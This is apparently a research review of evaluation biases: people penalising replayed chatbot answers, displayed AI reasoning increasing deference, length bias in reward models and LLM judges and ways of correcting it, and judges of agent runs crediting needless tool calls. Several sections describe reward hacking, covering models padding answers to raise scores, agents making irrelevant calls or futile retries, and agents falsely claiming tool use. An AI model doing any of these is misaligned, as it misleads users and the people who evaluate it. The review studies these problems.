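Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a public website that randomly showed people an answer either streamed or all at once.

On compar:IA, a French government website, a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can then vote for one or declare a tie, and learns which models they were only afterwards. The site's designers expected speed to help a model, because people might take a fast answer as fluent or reliable. Some evidence supported this expectation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a 2020 study by Efendić and others in which people judged algorithms' predictions to be less accurate when they were slow. People see prediction as easy for an algorithm, so they gave no credit for the apparent effort.

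In March 2026, compar:IA began storing models' first answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the software chose at random, for that model's side of the screen, whether to stream a fresh answer or replay the model's stored answer to the same prompt. To make replays look like streaming, the code split the stored text into about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them, but a flaw in the server cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds from start to finish, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer.

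Over about two months, 11,699 answers were eligible for the draw, and 65% of them were replays. Visitors picked a winner in 1,005 of the conversations that included an eligible answer. In matchups between a replay and a fresh answer, the replay won only 22% of the time.

That figure mixes different prompts and models, some of which produced more replays than others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore compared answers to the same prompt, using a model that works roughly like this:

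chance that the left answer wins = usual chance for that prompt, pair of models and week + β × (L − R)

L is 1 if the left answer is a replay and 0 if it is fresh, and R is defined the same way for the right answer. If both answers are replays, or neither is, the bracket is zero and delivery makes no difference. The estimate of β was −25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. This is a large effect. By comparison, in the site's other votes, an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival gained about 14 points.

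The draw seems to have been random. For a given model and prompt, replays and fresh answers were almost the same length, and neither the time of day nor a visitor's past use of the site predicted which kind appeared. Replays also did not change how many visitors voted.

Every replay had first been a fresh answer to an earlier visitor, so the same text often appeared both streamed and all at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, a text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. The random draw did not assign most of these appearances, so this comparison is weaker evidence about cause, but differences in wording cannot explain the gap.

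Visitors could also attach labels to the answers when they voted. The table shows how much more or less often they gave each label to a replay than to a fresh answer, in percentage points:

| Label | Same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Useful | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

A text doesn't become less complete or less correct because it appears faster. Voters chose the labels when they voted, so the labels may be justifications for a choice they had already made. Either way, a developer who read the labels would conclude that the replayed answers had gaps and errors, and would see no sign that delivery had affected the votes. Asking raters for their reasons is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether presentation swayed them.

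Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still being written. Visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of individual answers when both sides were fresh. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer, and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. So people judged replays more harshly even when neither answer was visibly being written.

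The penalty may be smaller elsewhere. The site could replay answers only to prompts that people had entered before, and ten prompts accounted for 62% of the eligible answers. Many of the prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and many of the site's visitors are students.

A reward model trained on such votes normally receives only the text, so it can't learn to prefer streaming itself. Its training data would show the same text winning one vote and losing another, with nothing in the text to explain the difference. But if one model's answers appeared all at once more often than others', the reward model could learn to give that model's style lower scores.

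### Does a longer wait earn credit?

If people reward effort, answers that take longer to write might win more votes. This is difficult to test because long answers and hard questions both take time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng first measured how slow each streamed answer was for its length, compared with other answers from the same model in the same month. They then used congestion to isolate delays unrelated to the question. When a provider's servers are busy, its models answer every question more slowly. How slowly a model answers other visitors on the same day therefore predicts how long a given visitor waits.

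In 80,205 votes, a congestion delay that doubled the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by about −2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.4 to +1.4. Voters gave no detectable credit for slower streaming, and the interval excludes a gain of more than 1.4 points. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from a base of 23%. Most of that drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, people were also less likely to continue after a slow reply.

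Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found that people gave a chatbot some credit for making them wait. In their controlled experiment, 240 people used a chatbot for three tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker. Each person had a fixed wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. The text then streamed at the same speed for everyone.

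People rated the chatbot's answers as more thoughtful after a delay of 9 seconds (an average of 6.09 on a seven-point scale) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). The delay had no detectable effect on trust, clarity or the three other ratings, or on how people used the chatbot. With seven ratings to test, the difference in usefulness could easily be chance, and the evidence that delay affected ratings of thoughtfulness is only moderately strong.

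Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% described little or no effect, and only 31% read the delay as effort, a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical problem or found the wait frustrating.

The two studies are compatible because they looked at different delays. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and kept the writing speed fixed, whereas congestion on compar:IA lengthened the whole wait, up to the last word. The website also shows neither answer until both models have begun, so voters cannot tell which model was slow to start, and a pause that might have made one model look thoughtful could not help it win.

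The measures also differed. Tan and colleagues asked people directly about thoughtfulness, and each person had experienced only one length of delay. Voters on compar:IA chose between two answers on whatever grounds they liked. A small rise in apparent thoughtfulness might not change which answer someone prefers.

### Perceived effort or ease of reading?

The compar:IA result may reflect a labor illusion, in which people mark down an answer because they didn't see the model work for it, but a replay also changes how easy the text is to follow. Streaming guides readers through an answer at a steady pace, while text that appears all at once invites skimming. It may also look like a stock reply, which it was in this case.

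Chen, Zhu and Zheng say that their data cannot separate these explanations. Slower streaming earned no credit, which both explanations predict. If people credit the sight of the work, speed should not matter because the same text shows the same work, much as the travel website gained nothing from a longer search. Slowing the text below reading speed should not help either if people benefit from a readable pace.

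Other experiments they cite give the reading explanation some support. Zhou and others found in 2025 that people rated identical texts slightly higher when the words appeared a little faster than average reading speed, which was also the pace people found most comfortable. Jin and Gong reported in 2026 that people more readily accepted AI responses that appeared word by word instead of line by line, because they felt more immersed.

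Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose an experiment that could settle the question. Participants would see the same answer either streamed at a readable pace or delivered mostly in a final burst, and half would be told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. This disclosure should weaken a preference for streaming if people prefer it because it looks like effort, but make no difference if they prefer it because it is easier to read. Until someone runs such a test, the compar:IA votes are strong evidence that delivery changes how people judge content, but weak evidence that they reward effort.

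### What displayed reasoning does to trust

An agent's reasoning shows its work and also contains arguments for its result. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people decide when to overrule it.

In their preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer, which was determined by a formula based on education, experience and personality fit, with personality fit counting most. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI knew the candidate's personality fit. For the next 20, only the participants knew it, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. The researchers designed the task so that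 people who knew the personality fit would be more accurate than the AI.

One group saw only a spinner with a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation. In the second half, when participants knew more than the AI, their final decisions matched its recommendation in 77.3% of cases without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning led people to side with the less informed AI in about one more case in 25.

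The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference. Chen, Gao and Liang had expected it might, since earlier research on persuasion generally found longer arguments more persuasive. If people were crediting the AI for effort, they credited it for showing any reasoning at all and gave little or no extra credit for more. But the arguments themselves may have persuaded people, regardless of how much effort they suggested. Distinguishing these explanations would require a group shown text that looked like reasoning but didn't support the recommendation.

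The agreement rates don't show how often the reasoning led people to accept wrong answers, because they combine correct and incorrect recommendations. Some of the additional agreement was probably harmless. Learning a candidate's personality fit improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw extensive reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. But part of the gap could arise because reasoning also made people somewhat more accurate in the first half, when relying on the AI was sensible, which left them less room to improve.

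The opposite result was also plausible, because a model's reasoning often includes doubts, self-checks and inconsistencies that could help a careful reader notice a mistake. But in this experiment the researchers had shortened and tidied the reasoning, and participants never found out whether their decisions were right. People who can check an agent's claims against its tool results may be harder to persuade.

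## Do reward models and LLM judges prefer longer answers?

Visitors to compar:IA tended to vote for the longer answer, and a reward model trained on such votes can learn to score longer answers higher. A reward model has length bias if it scores longer answers, or shorter ones, higher than their quality justifies.

The reward models studied in 2023 strongly favoured longer answers. Newer ones give padded maths solutions lower scores, but most still slightly favour longer answers to general requests. LLM judges differ in how they rate padded answers, and rewording a judge's prompt can reverse its preference. All these findings concern single answers, not agents' runs.

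### How length becomes a shortcut

A slight preference for longer answers in the training data is enough to start a reward model's bias toward length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three public collections of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one of them from a prompt designed to make it worse. The longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the collection.

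The reward models trained on these pairs relied on length far more than that tilt would suggest. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and correlated the answers' lengths with their scores. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

To find out why, they tracked the gap between each reward model's scores for the two answers in every training pair as training went on. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, which means the models had learned little from them. The pairs that the models ranked confidently were mostly those in which the longer answer was preferred. When the models were confident and wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer. They had learned to favor length from a small set of easy pairs and had learned very little from pairs where the preference depended on content.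 The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human choice only 61.5% of the time, not much better than the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer answer.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the shortcut, because a model can raise its score more easily by adding words than by reasoning better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes verbosity as one of several surface features that models exaggerate for this reason. In the WebGPT experiment, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230.

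### How much of the gain was length?

Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared scores within each bin. If answers of the same length score no higher after training than before, the model has gained reward only by writing longer answers.

| Training data | Longer answer preferred | Tokens before and after | Gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
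|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on little data, because few answers before training were as long as those after it. A second run, with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, kept answers shorter and made the comparison fairer. The share not due to length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack's answers were close to the maximum length at the start, so there was less to gain by lengthening them.

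The researchers also threw out the learned reward and trained on length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward depends only on an answer's length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. Yet LLM judges preferred the WebGPT model trained on this reward to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. On Stack, the length-only reward produced a 59% preference rate and the learned reward 58%. On RLCD, the rates were 64% and 63%, respectively.

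The judges may have had some length bias too, but it can't fully explain their preferences. When the researchers kept the longest of every eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained model, but won only 48% of the time. Training for length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well as longer. The experiment is therefore damning for the reward models, which barely did better than counting words, but it does not show that the extra length was worthless.

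### Telling length apart from quality

In a padding test, researchers lengthen an answer without adding information and check whether its score changes. In the reverse test, they cut a complete answer short, and a good evaluator should prefer the longer version. They can also compare only answers of similar length, or pair a long wrong answer with a short correct one. These designs all require control over the answers. Organisers of public leaderboards don't have that control, but they can adjust the results statistically.

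AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could game it just by prompting a model for more detail. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when asked to answer "with as much detail as possible" and 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

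Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts with a regression fitted to the judge's preferences:

chance of winning = logistic( model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction )

The logistic function is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term is the model's general lead over the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. In the middle term, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each additional paragraph counts for less. The length-controlled win rate is the model's predicted chance of winning with the middle term set to zero, averaged over all the instructions.

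Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with a model term of −0.2, and that the length coefficient φ is 0.8. Suppose also that the instruction term is zero and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the total is 0.41 and the model wins 60% of the time. Without the length term, the total is −0.2 and the win rate is 45%, so the model looked better than the baseline only because its answers were longer. At two standard deviations the raw win rate would be 64%, and beyond that it would hardly rise.

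The correction reduced the effect of the verbosity prompts. The baseline model's score had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and it now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

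Dubois and colleagues demonstrated a weakness in their own method. They cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lost, but because the intact ones won, the regression attributed the losses to brevity and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The adjustment raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Holding φ closer to zero reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

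The same confusion can arise when a model isn't padding its answers. If it writes more when it has more useful information to give, the regression may attribute part of the value of that information to length and then remove it. The length-controlled win rate works well against padding as a leaderboard tactic, but it can't show whether the judge was wrong to reward the longer answers.

### Do newer reward models lean short?

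The developers of several recent reward models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four of these models and an older one from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa. They used grade-school maths problems because correctness is easy to check. Each problem had a correct solution, an incorrect one, and a padded version of the correct one. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

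| Reward model | Correct solution unpadded | Correct solution padded | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

At first sight the newer models prefer shorter answers, while the older model certainly prefers longer ones. The older model can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, so its 83.7% doesn't reflect an ability to judge maths. It would still look like a capable evaluator on a test set in which the correct answers happened to be longer.

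For the newer models, the table shows that padding reduces a correct solution's lead, but not that these models generally prefer short answers to long ones. The unpadded correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so that column compares answers of nearly equal length. The padded solutions averaged 477 words, and all four models still chose the long correct solution over the short incorrect one more often than not. The padding may also have made the solutions worse. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, wrote it under instructions to make each solution at least two to three times longer, and any mistakes or repetition it introduced would justify a lower score.

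Other results from Fein and colleagues count against a general preference for short answers. On RewardBench 2, a broad test set, the newer models' scores rose with answer length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0.61 for DeBERTa). These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they partly reflect which prompts call for long answers. Comparing 64 answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. On the general requests in AlpacaEval, three of the four newer models still scored longer answers somewhat higher, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13, while AllenAI-Llama-8B scored them slightly lower (−0.06). On maths problems, all four models' correlations were within 0.03 of zero.

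So the same reward model can penalise padding in a maths solution and mildly favour length in an essay. A developer who saw only the maths table might add a bonus for length to compensate, which would make the bias towards length worse on most other requests.

### LLM judges disagree about padding

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on two sets of answer pairs. For the first set, a language model expanded 50 short answers, typically from 64 words to 178, without adding facts. For the second, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was better. An unbiased judge should call the first set ties and pick the longer answers in the second, while a judge that only counts words would pick the longer answers in both.

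The expansion score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The second column of scores comes from a prompt that asked the judge to reason step by step before deciding.

| Judge | Expansion score, plain prompt | Expansion score, step-by-step prompt | Chose complete answer over cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
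| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

Every judge could recognise a complete answer, but they differed in how they treated filler. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favoured it, while Claude and GPT-4o showed no clear preference. Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers concise answers, because chance could easily produce that value with only 50 pairs.

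A judge's preference for length also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o was neutral about length but favoured longer answers when asked to reason first. Adding a scoring rubric to the step-by-step prompt raised Claude's length-bias score to +0.14 and Llama's to +0.56, perhaps because the rubric awarded points for completeness and depth of reasoning. Some of these prompts brought the judges closer to human preferences overall, so a developer could improve a judge's average agreement with people while increasing its length bias.

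The first set is also flawed because the supposed expansion was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by which answer was longer, so the scores measure a preference for length more than a preference for filler. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by newer models. Each judge needs to be tested with the prompt it will use.

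Longer answers often have more headings and lists, so an apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content. A test of length therefore has to hold formatting constant.

### Ways of correcting the score

Singhal and colleagues tried to reduce length bias by balancing the training data. They discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. On Stack this worked well. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and a model trained on the new reward wrote shorter answers, which judges preferred to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, so without length it had learned almost nothing. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though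 length no longer predicted the winner in the training data.

A simpler approach is to subtract a length penalty from the reward during training. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of the three datasets because the reward stopped rising. On RLCD, the penalty cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred the shorter answers to the unpenalised model's only 44% of the time.

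A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for every extra word, whereas a fitted correction first estimates how scores vary with length. Huang and others (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against length across a large pool of answers, then subtract it from the scores. This can create a bias toward shorter answers because the pool mixes prompts. For example, an easy prompt might have answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and a hard prompt might have answers of 400 and 500 words that both score 4. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.9 for every 100 words. Subtracting that line puts the shorter answer 0.9 points ahead in both pairs.

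Fein and colleagues applied the fitted correction to their five reward models. Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. A developer who picks the best of several samples is comparing answers to the same prompt, so that is where the score needs to be fair. After the correction, all four newer models favoured shorter answers to general requests and longer solutions to maths problems.

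Fein and colleagues proposed a correction that works inside the reward model. Before it outputs a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over padded correct solutions, did the same for the unpadded ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction, p, that roughly stands for verbosity. They then removed whatever part of h lies along it:

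corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, the correction lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p). For example, if w · p is 0.5 and padding raises p · h from 1 to 3, padding adds one point to the score through this direction, and the correction removes it. If w · p is negative, as it might be in a model that penalises padding, the correction restores the lost points, so the same procedure can correct a bias for or against padding.

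It did so in the maths test. DeBERTa's accuracy with padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, in line with its real ability. The newer models' accuracy rose from 56–71% to 70–81%, although Skywork-Llama-8B's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 maths solutions, average accuracy was 62.1% uncorrected, 62.8% with the direction removed and 61.2% with the fitted curve.

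The researchers were comparing their own method with a rival on the measure that best suits theirs, and the differences in accuracy are small. Removing the direction also didn't always help. On general requests, it lowered the length-controlled win rate of the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B chose. This was the only newer model that had slightly favoured short answers on those requests.

### Correcting length can feed another bias

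Even a correction that makes answers shorter may do harm elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting up to 8 points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times. At the highest penalty:

- Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended.
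- The confidence that the model stated in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.
- The chance that a correct answer came with more stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.
- Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change.

Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Reward models give higher scores for several surface features, and when a correction stops one of them from raising the score, training pushes the model toward the others.

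A made-up example shows how this can happen. A careful 200-token answer that states its doubts scores 5, and a confident wrong answer of 150 tokens scores 4. With a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, the careful answer drops to −3 and the confident one to −2, so training now favours the wrong answer. The reward model's bias towards confidence is unchanged, but the careful answer loses more points because stating doubts makes it longer.

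The reward model in this experiment favors confident answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked them above incorrect ones 27 percentage points less often. This makes the explanation plausible, but the training experiment doesn't prove it. Shorter answers also leave less room for working things out, which could lower accuracy on open-ended questions even if the reward model did not favor confidence. Repeating the training with a reward model corrected for both biases would help separate the two explanations. The penalty did not significantly change another untargeted bias, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken opinion.

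Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check is sufficient. They construct four cases with the same test answers, the same scores before and after correction, and the same true quality. The cases differ only in the model the developer then trains. In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it improves the answers but strengthens a different bias. In the third, it strengthens a different bias without improving the answers, and in the fourth, it makes the answers worse. Any score computed from the fixed set is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every answer.

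The proof shows that a fixed test can be fooled, but not that it usually is. The remedy is to train a model on the corrected reward, or use that reward to pick the best of many samples, and then measure both the quality of the resulting answers and any biases the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found that none reported all the evidence required. Twelve showed that answers improved after training or selection but did not measure the other biases.

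### Do longer answers win because they contain more?

Perhaps evaluators favour long answers because people want them, and people want them because they contain more information. There is good evidence for part of this. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Hu and others split an answer's win rate into two parts, one that depends on how much information the answer contains and one that does not depend on length. Longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. The success of training on length alone and the judges' ability to spot answers that had been cut short also suggest this.

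DeBERTa, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewarded padding, so a preference for more information can't be the whole explanation. Borisov and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chiang and Lee that used questions whose answers were already in the prompt. As judge, GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong and the short alternative was right, a choice that wanting more information can't justify.

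How much detail people want also depends on the question. Borisov and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer short answers to simple questions and want complex explanations only when the subject requires them. Their benchmark measures how many characters a model writes beyond a minimal sufficient answer on 304 requests for which a very short answer is enough, such as naming a capital city or giving a one-line command. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied about tenfold. Because the benchmark doesn't measure what evaluators reward, it can't show that biased rewards caused the excess. But the same requests would make a good test for evaluators, since extra length adds little to the answers.

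Several popular measures can't be used to test the objection. As with agents' runs, a correlation between length and score may only mean that the longer answers are better. The length-controlled win rate removes the effect of length whether or not the judge was right to reward it, and the share of reward gained through length doesn't show whether the longer answers were more useful. Testing the objection requires pairs of answers in which length and information don't increase together, such as an answer and a padded version of it, a long wrong answer and a short correct one, or two answers of equal length that differ in content.

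Neither Fein and colleagues nor Soumik gave their padded pairs to human raters. Fein and colleagues assumed that a correct solution should beat an incorrect one, however wordy the incorrect one is, which few people would dispute. Soumik assumed that an answer and its expanded version are equally good, which is less obvious, because a slower explanation can be easier to follow even if it adds no facts. If people preferred the expanded answers as often as Llama 3.3 did, that judge would be reproducing a human preference, and the question would become whether the people were biased.

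## Do judges of agent runs reward unnecessary steps?

Unlike a model writing a single answer, an agent can lengthen its record by calling tools it doesn't need, repeating a call that has already failed, or asking the user for something it already knows. One research group reports that judges give credit for such steps, but does not say how often. Other work suggests that judges can spot repeated actions when asked about them, but it is much less clear whether they mark a run down for repetition when they aren't asked.

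### Pairs that test whether tools were needed

Wang and colleagues report judges giving credit for unnecessary steps. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of runs, of which 275 mainly test whether the agent recognises that its tools are no use. Either the request needs no tool, so the agent should just answer, or it needs a tool the agent lacks, so the agent should say so and suggest an alternative.

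To build the pairs, Wang and colleagues took tasks and working tools from a public collection called Toucan and ran agents on each task several times, varying the model, the instructions and the random seed. About 70% of the benchmark's runs are unaltered attempts. In another 22%, a language model introduced a fault through small edits, typically by rewording a good run's messages without changing its tool calls. The researchers made the remaining 8% by using fixed rules to insert faults, such as an unnecessary tool call or a repeat of a failed one.

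The panel of three LLM judges then scored every run from 1 to 5, using a rubric written for that type of task. For the 275 pairs about tool need, a run scores 1 if it claims to have used a tool without calling it, and 3 if it calls a tool when a direct answer would do. Wang and colleagues paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones and kept a pair only if an LLM judge confirmed the order in a separate head-to-head comparison. Two people checked 80 of the 275 pairs against the same rubric, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. The labels on the other 195 pairs come only from LLMs.

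Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators of three kinds. Some reward models read one run at a time and output a score. Others read both runs, write a critique and pick a winner. General LLM judges do the same without special training. For each kind, the table shows how often evaluators chose the run the panel preferred, from the worst evaluator to the best.

| Kind of evaluator | Number tested | Tool need (275 pairs) | Recovery from errors (361 pairs) |
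|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that score single runs | 6 | 55–67% | 49–75% |
| Reward models that compare two runs | 3 | 61–69% | 62–67% |
| General LLM judges | 12 | 50–76% | 52–75% |

The median evaluator scored 61% on tool need, where guessing would score 50%. With 275 pairs, chance can move a score by about six points either way, so the weakest evaluators may have done no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 76%. Qwen-Plus had the highest average across the whole benchmark but scored only 64% here. The evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since appeared.

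An evaluator can score low on these pairs without favoring needless tool calls, because the most common fault among the rejected runs was a false claim about using a tool. In one pair, a parent asks whether to leave early for soccer practice in Tampa Bay because of storms, and the agent's only tools search for wallpaper. In both runs, the agent says it has no weather tool, then wrongly offers to look up the weather with other tools. The panel rejected the run in which the agent also asked whether the parent had a preferred website or app, which implied that the agent could browse the web. Neither run calls a tool, so picking the wrong one doesn't show whether an evaluator favors effort.

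### The reported "effort bias"

Wang and colleagues also looked at why evaluators failed, and named one of several recurring patterns "effort bias". When a task needs no tools, judges often penalise a direct answer and reward an agent that makes unnecessary calls, as if more tool use meant more help. The researchers warn that agents could exploit this by making irrelevant calls.

A related pattern appeared when something went wrong during a run. Judges tended to give credit for any retry, even one that repeated exactly the call that had just failed. One of the benchmark's pairs shows the difference they should have noticed. Two agents are drawing a layout. The first gets an error message about the colour format, adds the missing value, and the drawing works. The second asks for an image of the canvas and receives only a header line. It sends the identical request twice more and gets the same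 header each time, although another of its tools could have returned the pixels. A judge that notes only that both agents tried again would miss this. (An identical retry isn't always futile, since an overloaded server may well respond the second time.)

Wang and colleagues say "often" and "tend to" but give no rate for either pattern, so their work doesn't show whether effort bias explains most of the errors on the 275 pairs or only a handful. Their data could supply the rate, because the fixed rules inserted unnecessary calls and futile retries into known runs. Each evaluator's accuracy on those pairs alone would show how often it preferred the padded version.

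The closest published figures are for recovery from errors, where futile retries were the most common fault in the rejected runs. Judges chose the better run in 49% to 75% of pairs. But in some of the rejected runs, the agent gave up too early or invented results. On the easier single-request planning tasks, where redundant calls and unfinished work were the main faults, the best judges chose the better run in almost 85% of pairs, so some judges apparently do penalise redundancy.

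The panel may also have shared the bias and sometimes labelled the more laborious run as the better one. An evaluator with the same bias would then have scored a point for agreeing. The rubric makes this less likely by listing unnecessary calls as a fault.

A flawed evaluator can still help choose among an agent's attempts. Wang and colleagues had several evaluators choose among four attempts by the same agent at tasks from a separate tool-calling benchmark. Random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect chooser would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, about half of the possible gain, so any credit it gave for effort did not stop it from choosing better than chance.

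### Could length explain the errors?

Token count alone is a poor explanation for these evaluators' errors, although many of them like longer answers. In the pairs about tool need, preferred runs average 1,363 tokens and rejected runs 1,358. About 1,000 of those tokens describe the available tools and are identical within a pair, which leaves roughly 360 tokens against 355. With averages this close, a general preference for longer runs would not push an evaluator towards the rejected ones.

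Rejected runs and their partners can have the same average length even when the runs within each pair differ. A rejected run with a needless call may be longer than its partner, and one that wrongly refuses to help may be shorter, so the differences cancel out. Ruling out length as an explanation would require comparing lengths within each pair, separately for each fault.

Length also makes runs harder to judge. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens, but several evaluators fell below chance on inputs above 32,000. People relied more on the blacksmith's hours when the picture of the armour was blurry, and a judge that can't follow a long run might similarly rely on how busy the agent looks. Length can't explain the effort bias in the pairs about tool need, though, because those runs average only 2.2 turns.

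### A padding test for agent runs

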